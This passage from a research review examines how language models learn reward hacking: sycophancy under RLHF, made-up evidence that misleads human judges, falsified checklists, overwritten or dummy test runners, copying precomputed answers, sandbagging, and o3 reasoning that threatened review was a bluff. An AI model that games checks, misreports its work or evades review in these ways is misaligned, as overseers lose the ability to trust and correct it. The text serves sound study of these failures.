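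However, a weak preference in the data can have a large effect after training. Among the Anthropic pairs that differed in agreeableness, the odds in favour of the more agreeable reply were 35.5 to 24.9, or 1.43 to 1. A reward model that attributed this entirely to agreement would give the agreeable reply an extra reward of $\log 1.43$, or about 0.35. Even with $\beta=0.1$, a drift penalty five times as strong as in the earlier examples, ideal training would multiply the odds of the agreeable reply by $\exp(0.35/0.1)$, or about 35. This is an upper estimate, because a good reward model would attribute some of the preference to the user being right, and real training stops well short of the ideal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly worry that data which rewards agreement for good reasons could still teach a model that agreement itself is rewarded.

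### Convincing people of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that RLHF can teach a model to fool people, because it compares how well people judged outputs from before and after the training. The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a model reads a long passage, picks one of two answers to a question and argues for it. In APPS, it writes a program to solve a problem. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each argument and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

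RLHF made people approve the outputs more often, but it barely changed how many were correct. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (points) | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, human verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
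| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model made up statistics, and the judge cited them as the reason for agreeing. The model's programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on tests they wrote themselves, and some wrong programs passed all of them. The students spent slightly longer on these programs, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

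The flawed reward was probably the cause, because when Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less when they were wrong. No reward was designed to encourage deception, and the results can be explained without assuming the models knew they were misleading anyone. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the judges were in a hurry, though people who rate replies for real assistants often are too.

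The programming half of the experiment is less clearly about RLHF than the paper's title suggests. No suitable set of human ratings existed, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule to imitate how the students checked code, and it matched the students' verdicts almost as well as the students matched each other. But a program checked the result, so this was also RLVR with poor tests. The same training taught the model both to pass a weak automatic check and to fool people.

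### A flattering update and a fondness for goblins

The best-known failure of this kind in a released product was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

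The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and reports no test that separates the effects of the changes, so the thumbs data is a plausible but unproven cause.

OpenAI also tested the update on a small group of users before release, and the users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. In doing so, it made much the same mistake as in training, where it had also treated users' approval as a measure of what was good for them.

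After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for sounding like "Nerdy", a personality users could select. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score a response higher if it mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses.

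OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate when it wasn't. Some of the model's outputs became example answers for later fine-tuning, and GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

Rogero places the goblins in a line of development that starts with the boat race and the robot hand. The mechanism is similar, since the reward overvalued something its designers hadn't intended. But the case is weak evidence on whether early chat assistants gamed their training, because it happened years later, to models from a company that by then also trained on outcomes. A goblin in a metaphor also rarely makes a reply worse, so it wouldn't count as reward hacking under a definition that requires harm.

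### Gaming within a single conversation

If a model can learn an exploit without any change to its weights, training on flawed rewards can't be the only source of exploits. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested this with two chat models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In the main task, a user asked the model to make sure everything on a checklist had been done before an experiment started. The experiment was already running, and the model had not done the items assigned to it. The model could earn the reward only by editing the checklist to hide this. After each failed attempt, it saw its score, had to reflect on how to improve it, and tried again in the same conversation.

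GPT-4o-mini falsified the checklist in none of 10,000 separate single attempts but in 2 per cent of conversations with feedback. Extra attempts alone can't explain the difference, because the single-attempt result implies a true rate of at most about 0.03 per cent, or at most 0.3 per cent over ten independent attempts. GPT-4o falsified it in 0.2 per cent of single attempts. None of the models was trained further during the conversations. With feedback, the other three falsified the checklist more often than GPT-4o-mini, in up to 97 per cent of conversations, and the more capable models needed fewer rounds.

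These results count against the claim that a model must train on outcome rewards before it exploits a task. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a model needs some kind of reward. The conversation included a score and repeated requests to raise it, so the model was still optimising for a score, though its weights didn't change. All four models had also been through some reinforcement learning. The study didn't include a model with only imitation training, which would have been a better test. The task also gave no credit for honesty, so 97 per cent is not an estimate of what these models would do in ordinary use.

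Judges can fail in the same way. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised college application essays five times, using scores and comments from a second copy of itself. The copy's scores climbed well above those of human readers, who thought the last versions had got worse. A fresh copy that saw one essay at a time agreed with the human readers. This suggests that the inflated scores came partly from the judge growing more lenient over a shared conversation, and not only from the author learning what scored well. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, whereas greater capability made the problem worse in the checklist study. This may be because the scoring rule stayed fixed in the checklist study, while the judge in the essay study improved along with the author.

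*COBALT* (2026) reports that even the latest models give in to faulty feedback on programming tasks where they have to keep a correct program despite incorrect tests. The models couldn't edit the tests, so the exploit was to change the program to fit the tests. Older assistants did something similar when a user asked whether they were sure.

Rogero goes further, arguing that gaming doesn't require reinforcement learning. His example is a network trained on labelled chest X-rays to detect pneumonia, which learned to recognise hospitals where the disease was more common. This fits the broad definition of specification gaming, but counting it stretches the term to cover any misleading pattern in training data.

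### Judges and environments

Defenders of the original argument can reasonably reply that flattery, length and false confidence only change a judge's opinion of a text, whereas the boat's circling and GenProg's deletion of files required actions and an automatic score, which a chat window did not offer. On this view, RLHF produced a milder, related behaviour, and the old one returned only when developers gave language models tools and rewarded them for results.

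The distinction is real, but it reflects what a model has access to more than what it tends to do. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned from an automatic score and still came to fool people. When the checklist study gave chat models a file to edit and a visible score, they exploited both. So the fact that early assistants rarely exploited their environments is poor evidence that RLHF had made them less inclined to cheat.

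The premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. Chat assistants rarely exploited environments, but they did exploit judges, as the grasping hand had. This supports the claim that tampering with tests and files was new to most users of chat assistants, but not the stronger claim that gaming began with RLVR, because learned rewards had already produced gaming.

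## What comparisons of released models show about training and capability

RLVR did not introduce gaming, but it may have made language models much more likely to exploit their tasks. If outcome rewards are responsible for exploits, and only one of two models with the same starting point is trained on them, that model should exploit more often, even when doing so takes no skill. If capability is responsible, two equally capable models should exploit at about the same rate, however their developers trained them.

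### Four pairs of models in eight settings

The main evidence comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who built eight settings in which an action scores well but is not what users or developers want. In the sales setting, the model plays a salesperson who is $45,000 short of a quota on the last day of the quarter. Only one sale, worth about $30,000, is valid, so the model can reach the quota only by recording an invalid one, such as a colleague's. In the data-entry setting, the model has to summarise three articles, but one file is empty. A script checks only the number and length of the summaries, and the model exploits this if it invents the missing summary without saying so.

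Two more settings use programming problems, one easy set and one hard, in which one test expects a wrong output. The model counts as exploiting the task if its program passes every test, including the incorrect one. The other four settings involve no code. A customer-service bot can withhold the rating link from rude customers, and an email assistant can hide a message that recommends a rival assistant. In two multiple-choice settings, the prompt reveals that a wrong or misaligned answer will score well.

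Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models in these settings: DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two training stages of OLMo 3. In every pair, the model with more reinforcement learning had the higher exploit rate. The relative increase was 32 per cent for OLMo, 56 per cent for DeepSeek, and as much as 170 per cent for one of the others. The average rate across models rose in seven of the eight settings. It rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings, which include data entry, and by 43 per cent in the rest.

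The rate rose by 301 per cent, which is a quadrupling, but some of the increase is probably due to greater capability. The models with less reinforcement learning sometimes made too little progress in complicated settings, such as data entry, to have a chance to cheat. The programming settings have a similar problem, because an exploit counts only if the program passes all the tests. If a model uses an exploit but can't solve the rest of the problem, it is therefore recorded as not cheating.

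In general, a measured exploit rate is the product of two chances:

$$P(\text{exploit})=P(\text{gets far enough})\times P(\text{exploits, having got that far})$$

As an invented example, suppose a model gets far enough to cheat in 20 per cent of its attempts and cheats in half of those, so that it cheats in 10 per cent of all attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 80 per cent and the model still cheats in half of those attempts, the overall rate rises to 40 per cent, a 300 per cent increase with no change in propensity. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues don't separate how often a model gets far enough to cheat from how often it then does, so the coding result can't show how much of the rise comes from propensity.

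The rise of 43 per cent is smaller but easier to interpret, because choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question or hiding an email takes almost no skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately chose exploits that weaker models could manage. They suggest that the rise was larger in coding because developers train reasoning models on a lot of code. The models may have learned similar exploits during that training, or training without such exploits may have made them more inclined to exploit tests.

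Ambiguous instructions complicate the result somewhat. The sales prompt describes the quota as the model's top priority and includes only an instruction to "avoid" discounts of more than 10 per cent, so a model that records a sale at 21 per cent off may have interpreted this as what the company wants. Strictly forbidding the invalid sales reduced exploit rates in the sales setting almost to zero, but a similar prohibition had much less effect in the programming settings. Both models in a pair had the same prompt, so ambiguity can't explain the difference between them, but reinforcement learning may have changed how a model interprets an unclear prompt.

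### What the "before" models had already learned

None of these pairs completely isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek started R1 from V3's base model, which had no chat training, though Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe R1 as trained from V3. The finished V3 and R1 are therefore separate models built from the same base. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that V3 also went through reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, adds that V3's rewards came partly from rules and partly from learned models.

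The OLMo pair is also unusual because its "before" model had learned to imitate reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both of which had higher exploit rates than their siblings. Its "after" model was trained on preferences as well as outcomes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues therefore weren't surprised that this pair showed the smallest rise. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) points out that major developers made outcome training a default after R1, so some of the other "before" models may also have had it.

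If the "before" models had already picked up some of the tendency, these comparisons probably understate the effect of outcome rewards. But the developers changed other things between the two models in each pair, including the example answers, so some of the rise may come from those changes instead.

### More reasoning from the same model

Letting a reasoning model reason for longer can make it more capable without retraining, which allows a rough test of capability with training held fixed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high reasoning effort, which for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro meant about 2,500 and 16,000 tokens. All six exploited more at high effort. If effort made no difference, all six would change in the same direction only about one time in 32. However, the effect was small, and the error bars overlapped for three of the six models.

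Results also varied considerably around the average. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to fewer exploits. In the sales setting, the Claude models cheated less when they reasoned for longer, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. The two Claude models also cheated at least as often with no reasoning as at high effort.

Longer reasoning may help a model find an exploit, but it can also help the model identify the exploit as unintended. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model and the task. However, longer reasoning is only one kind of capability, and these exploits were easy to find. Reasoning might matter much more for an exploit that takes twenty steps.

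### A larger gap between DeepSeek's models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a much larger difference between two DeepSeek models. The benchmark gives a model a command line, a Python interpreter and multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up a program or rebuilding a damaged dataset. Every task has an honest solution. One task is to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 instead looked through the folders, found a file of precomputed answers that the task description didn't mention, and copied them in two calls. The grader accepted the answers, but a separate set of rules applied to the record of the run marked the copying as an exploit.

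DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3's base model with reinforcement learning alone, without example answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. Each attempt was a written answer to a question, so R1-Zero had no folders to search and no grading scripts to edit. If it tampers with such scripts in Thaman's tests, this training can't have directly reinforced that exploit.

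Thaman calls V3's training "SFT-focused", meaning that it relied mainly on example answers, but V3 also had some reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning, so it may exploit more than V3 because of the rewards it received, or because it never saw examples of how an assistant should behave. Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in their whole training after the base model, and describes the result as strong evidence of an association. R1 would have been a useful third model, since it had both example answers and heavy outcome training, but Thaman didn't test it.

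The two studies also differ greatly in the size of the effect. In Thaman's study, R1-Zero's exploit rate is 23 times V3's, whereas Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that R1's was about 1.6 times V3's. R1's additional training may explain part of this difference, but ratios also exaggerate differences when the starting rate is very low. Thaman's gap is 13.3 percentage points, and a 56 per cent rise from a starting rate of 25 per cent would be a similar 14 points.

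### Figures that don't fit the number of runs

Some of Thaman's percentages can't be simple shares of the runs described. Each model attempted ten instances in each of the four task families, and each instance had six separately scored steps. That makes 60 observations per family, so the lowest possible rate above zero is 1.7 per cent. But V3's reported rates in the four families are 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 per cent, and a rate that rounds to 0.4 per cent requires at least 223 observations.

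The overall rate has the same problem. The published confidence intervals fit about 275 observations per model, which is the 240 separate steps plus 35 longer chains of steps. Two exploits in 275 would be 0.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.1 to 2.6 per cent. Thaman reports that interval for V3, but gives the rate as 0.6 per cent, which would be 1.65 exploits. A weighted average could produce such a rate, but Thaman describes the figures as totals across instances.

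Another discrepancy is that the main text says the appendix reproduces excerpts of the models' reasoning verbatim, while the appendix calls them "synthetic reconstructions". The excerpts illustrate the finding that 72 per cent of exploits came with an explicit rationale, but readers can't use reconstructions to check how the models justified those exploits.

The automatic classifier also adds some uncertainty. Thaman checked 50 runs that the classifier had passed as honest and found no missed exploits, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7 per cent, far above V3's reported exploit rate. The models with reported rates near zero may therefore have exploited more often than reported.

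The gap between V3 and R1-Zero remains despite these problems. Even if V3's true rate were at the top of its interval and R1-Zero's at the bottom, the rates would be 2.6 and 10.0 per cent. But the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact ratio, at least until other researchers can check the run logs that Thaman has promised to release.

### Equal success, unequal exploit rates

Subject to that caution, Thaman's results for the wider group of models are hard to explain by a single cause. The table shows results for ten of the 13 models.

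| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
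| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

Capability on these tasks doesn't determine how often a model exploits them. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeed almost equally often, but o3 exploits the tasks in 11.8 per cent of runs and Opus in none. R1-Zero has the highest exploit rate, although nine of the other 12 models succeed more often. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rate is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

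Success rate is an imperfect measure of capability here because the grader can mark a run correct even if the model cheated. Some of o3's successes may be exploits, so its success rate without them could be lower. Opus would then be the more capable of the two, which would be even harder to reconcile with the idea that capability alone produces exploits.

Whether a model was trained with reinforcement learning doesn't determine its exploit rate either. Thaman says reinforcement learning was part of the training of the Claude 4.5 models, which had no recorded exploits on standard tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who tested earlier Claude models, also found the lowest exploit rates in those models and the highest in xAI's Grok 4.

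Thaman argues that the kind of training matters, not just whether a model had it. Outcome training dominates in the models that exploit most, such as o1 and o3, while in the Claude 4.5 models it is part of a broader effort to make them safe and helpful. The OpenAI models fit this explanation well, with exploit rates rising from 0.9 per cent for GPT-4o to 6.8 per cent for o1 and 11.8 per cent for o3. Thaman finds that exploit rates move in the same direction at Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

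The Anthropic comparison is questionable, however. Thaman treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as closer to a pure reasoning model than the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, and so counts the drop from 3.9 per cent to zero as support. In order of release, the rate rose from 0.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.9 per cent for 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to zero for Sonnet 4.5. Outside observers don't know how much reinforcement learning each model had, but Anthropic probably didn't use less for Sonnet 4.5 than for 3.7 Sonnet.

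A change in what Anthropic rewarded is at least as plausible an explanation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Anthropic partly attributed 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to write special cases for tests to training that had rewarded it. If Anthropic then fixed the training tasks that rewarded special cases, later models could have had more reinforcement learning and fewer exploits. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), an experiment with purpose-trained models, also supports this explanation, since ordinary reinforcement learning on code left exploit rates fairly low, while rewarding exploits raised them sharply.

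### Harder tasks and tighter environments

Every model exploited more on the harder versions of Thaman's tasks, which had two to ten times as much data, more decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, but the same available exploits. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard versions. This resembles the earlier formula, in which exploits take a larger share as honest passes become rarer. But nobody was training the models here, so they presumably already had the tendency to exploit.

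The apparent effect of training also depends on task difficulty. Between the standard and the harder tasks, the gap between V3 and R1-Zero widens from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points, but the ratio between their rates falls from 23 to about 6 because V3's rate rises more than sixfold. A developer who tests a model only on easy tasks could wrongly conclude that training had removed its tendency to cheat, when the tasks were just too easy to elicit it.

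Thaman argues that training like Claude's suppresses exploits only up to a threshold of difficulty, but two levels of difficulty can't distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise. Thaman acknowledges that the increases for the Claude 4.5 models, to 1.2 and 1.8 per cent, are too small to be statistically significant individually. The stronger evidence is that no model's exploit rate fell at the higher difficulty.

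Exploits also became more common in longer chains of tasks, with a sharp rise at five steps. Thaman attributes the rise to the fifth step being the first one that the model can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. But longer chains also give a model more chances to exploit. If it exploited 2 per cent of steps regardless of position, it would exploit at least once in 4 per cent of two-step chains and about 10 per cent of five-step chains. Thaman ran only five chains of each length per model, too few to tell these explanations apart.

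Changing the environment had a larger effect than most differences between models. Thaman tried four defences separately and then together.

| Defence | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| A protected grader with strict checks on the output format | 3.8% |
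| All four | 0.8% |

Models still completed 82.8 per cent of tasks with all four defences, compared with 83.2 per cent without them. The defences seem to work slightly better together than their separate effects would predict. If each independently removed its share of exploits, about 1.3 per cent would remain.

The starting figure of 6.5 per cent is puzzling, though. Thaman describes it as an average across all models and tasks, but the 13 standard exploit rates average 4.6 per cent. Including harder tasks could explain the higher figure, but that should also have lowered the success rate, which almost exactly matches the average of the standard success rates.

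Thaman's defences reduced exploits without changing any model. A model that would copy the answers can't do so when the file containing them is gone, but it may be just as inclined to. The chat window restricted early assistants even more than these defences restrict current models.

### Checkpoints from o3's training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues left open how exploit rates change during training. The closest available evidence comes from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in the same training run. Comparing checkpoints is more controlled than comparing two released models, because checkpoints share a starting point, a developer and most of their training.

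*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, an online post, compares an early and a late checkpoint from o3's reinforcement learning for capabilities with the version of o3 that OpenAI released. In the deliberately trivial environment, the prompt contains an instruction and a conflicting hint about what will earn a reward. The model games the environment if it follows the hint and outputs an odd number.

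The late checkpoint did this more often than the early one or the released o3, and the order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions. Any language model can output an odd number, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the early checkpoint's lower rate. This result is better evidence of a change in propensity than the coding results, although a model that pays more attention to hints could also be better at noticing them.

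The late checkpoint followed the hint when the researchers labelled it as a reward, but ignored it when they labelled it as a cost or a loss. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff. In another test, the late checkpoint decoded and followed a hint written in a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. Decoding the hint requires capability, so this test doesn't separate the effects of training and capability as the basic version does.

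A companion post by OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), examines o3's written reasoning. During this part of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of responses to alignment tests in which it wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Its ability to tell tests from real use, when asked directly, didn't improve significantly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that o3 had become more inclined to think about tests rather than better at recognising them. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the change, because in one environment the model reasoned more about oversight while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

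The same post also gives evidence that training does not steadily make a model cheat more. In one test, the model had to give a safety board a copy of its private answers to a survey. It reasoned more and more about what the test rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. The rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed across the training environments also stayed very low.

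That low rate is hard to explain if models learn to exploit tasks only because training rewards exploits. OpenAI may have missed some exploits, and even a few can have a large effect if training keeps reinforcing them. Alternatively, thinking about the grader may also help a model pass honestly, for instance by anticipating hidden tests. Honest success would then strengthen the habit, and the model could use it to cheat when a grader was easy to fool.

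Later training changed the behaviour again, reducing misaligned actions in one test and increasing them in another. In a test that pressed the model to falsify a log, they fell from 95.2 per cent at the late checkpoint to 0.7 per cent in the released o3. In a test where the model read that a high score would prevent its deployment, misaligned actions such as underperforming on purpose rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. The released o3 also exploited METR's research tasks in 30 per cent of runs, so OpenAI's changes after the late checkpoint hadn't removed the tendency.

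It is also unclear how much of the improvement is genuine. In the comments on the toy-environment post, one person argued that safety training had mostly stopped o3 from gaming, and for the right reasons. Another replied that o3 had partly learned to recognise tests of its alignment and behave well in them. OpenAI says it can't yet distinguish a model that has stopped thinking about its grader from one that has only stopped writing about it. It has also seen reasoning about rewards increase again when it gave models more capability training after their safety training, though it hasn't studied this in depth.

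## What happens when researchers train language models on flawed rewards

Developers usually change several things between releases and publish only some of the details. Researchers who train a model themselves can change one thing at a time, for example by training the same starting model twice on the same tasks, once with a loophole in the reward and once without it. If only the model trained with the loophole goes on to exploit its tasks, the loophole is the likely cause, because the rest of the training was the same. They can also measure how often the model used the exploit before training, and measure the intended outcome separately from the proxy reward.

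The claim that training by reward causes exploits could mean two things. Rewarding outcomes might make a model more likely to exploit loopholes even if only honest work ever earned the reward, or a model might learn to exploit them only when exploits earn the reward too. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by training a model with the loophole closed, but not by comparing released models. However, most such experiments use small models, planted loopholes and far less training than a commercial model gets.

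### Models from before RLVR

*From Rebound to Remedy* has the clearest control. It describes experiments on two small models from late 2024, Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B (about 3 billion). The researchers chose them because outcome training was not yet a standard part of development, so any exploits would have to come from the experiment itself.

The researchers trained the models on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. In the flawed version of the training, the model could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested doing so. Control models were trained the same way but could not overwrite the function. Afterwards, the researchers let all the trained models overwrite it and counted how often they did so to cheat. They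 measured honest success separately, with overwriting disabled.

| Model | Could overwrite the tests in training | Exploit rate afterwards | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |

Models trained on outcome rewards without the loophole hardly ever cheated, even when they later had the chance, while models given the same amount of training with the loophole cheated almost all the time. Neither model was good at programming, so an exploit this simple doesn't require much capability. Earlier outcome training doesn't seem to matter much either. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two newer models that had already had such training, had exploit rates of 79.0 and 75.2 per cent after the flawed training.

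The exploit took over in stages. In the first ten or so training steps, the models often overwrote the test function with real checks, which their own programs then failed. The paper calls this failed hacking, but the models may not have been trying to cheat. Programmers often write tests alongside their code, and a model trying to cheat would be unlikely to include checks it couldn't pass. After those early steps, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and mostly failed. From about step 25, they overwrote the tests again, this time with a function that only printed a message. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions with each model.

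The researchers suspected that the models went back to exploiting the tests because solving problems honestly earned too little reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to the exploit, but Llama, which solved fewer, did return to it. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could count towards learning at each step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models turned to the exploit.

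This agrees with the earlier formula, in which the exploit's share of attempts depends on how often the model passes honestly. But the formula doesn't easily explain a share as high as 99.9 per cent. Exploits and honest passes earned the same reward, so the starting model would have had to pass by cheating about a thousand times as often as by solving the problem. A more likely explanation is that the exploit worked on every problem, so each success made it more common on all of them, whereas an honest solution mostly helps with similar problems.

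### Exploits learned from examples

A loophole in the reward isn't always enough for a model to learn to exploit it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. One file contained the puzzle, with a blank for the answer, and another contained the test. The model could edit both, so it could fill in a correct answer, change the target to an easier one, or make the test always pass. The proxy reward was 1 if the test passed after any edits. The researchers also checked each answer against the original puzzle but didn't train on that result.

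When eight models went straight into this training, only two learned to exploit it, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The others got better at the puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues then added a common stage, fine-tuning on answers written by a stronger model. They collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of those were exploits, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. After fine-tuning, the models still hardly ever cheated. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, most of the larger models that had been honest before began to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating more than 96 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B stayed honest, and two smaller models cheated less than 20 per cent of the time.

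As a control, the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the rest of the training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its exploit rate stayed near zero, and it solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles, more than in any other version of the experiment. The reward had the same loophole in both runs, so the difference came from the examples. Before training on a small number of these examples, most of these models had apparently tried the exploit too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

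The examples also influenced which exploit the model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without examples, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

The cheating then spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, showing them up to three tests for each problem and hiding the rest. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4 per cent before this training to 41 per cent after all of it. Counting only solutions that pass prevents a model from seeming more honest just because it fails more often. The models also cheated in a different way, by writing the expected answers into their programs, so they had learned something more general than how to edit one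 test file.

The rise to 41 per cent combines the effects of the examples and the reward. The results for Qwen3-8B separate the two better: it cheated in 3 per cent of passing solutions after fine-tuning and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning, so most of the increase came with the reward. These figures depend on another language model's judgements, which showed moderate to substantial agreement with those of human reviewers.

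Imitation training therefore played a larger part in this experiment than the argument about outcome rewards implies. The model first learned the exploits by copying text, and the reward then made them common. However, o4-mini, a reasoning model, wrote that text, so Byrnes would trace the exploits to o4-mini's own reinforcement learning.

### Whether models find exploits unaided

Larger models can sometimes find the exploits themselves. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding tasks with loopholes. They never told the models about the loopholes, but they ordered the tasks in a way that encouraged exploration. Both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, while Kimi never announced it.

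Some tasks had tests that the model could not overwrite or pass with memorised answers. Yudelson and Ivanov expected these tasks to require real thought about each problem, but GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran all the commands with a dummy that always reported success. When asked to write a compression algorithm, a model stored the original data in a separate file and returned a short piece of text as the "compressed" version.

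The trained models also cheated more on tasks unlike their training, including Palisade's chess game, but not consistently. They usually tried the first exploit they found and then stopped. In one maze task, they could have found and read the file that computed the reward. They rarely did, but when they did, they exploited it successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a general drive to maximise reward. They also tested the models for wider misbehaviour, such as sabotage, and found almost none that the training had caused.

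This experiment modestly supports the view that capable models work out how a grader operates. GPT-OSS devised exploits it hadn't been shown, but it was much less inventive when the new task didn't resemble its training. The experiment compares the trained models only with the untrained ones, so it can't separate the effect of the loopholes from that of extra reinforcement learning on code.

Anthropic gave its models more help in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), where MacDiarmid and colleagues used coding tasks from the company's real training. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models first learned about the exploits either from the prompt or from fine-tuning on invented articles and blog posts that explained them. The models then learned to exploit the tasks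 and went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Yudelson and Ivanov relay a report that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without such help. If so, the study is good evidence of what happens once a model knows about a rewarded exploit, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary training leads a model to find one.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models, two from OLMo 3 and two from GPT-OSS. They used difficult programming problems with three loopholes, one of which let a program exit with a success signal before the tests had run. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway under most training settings.

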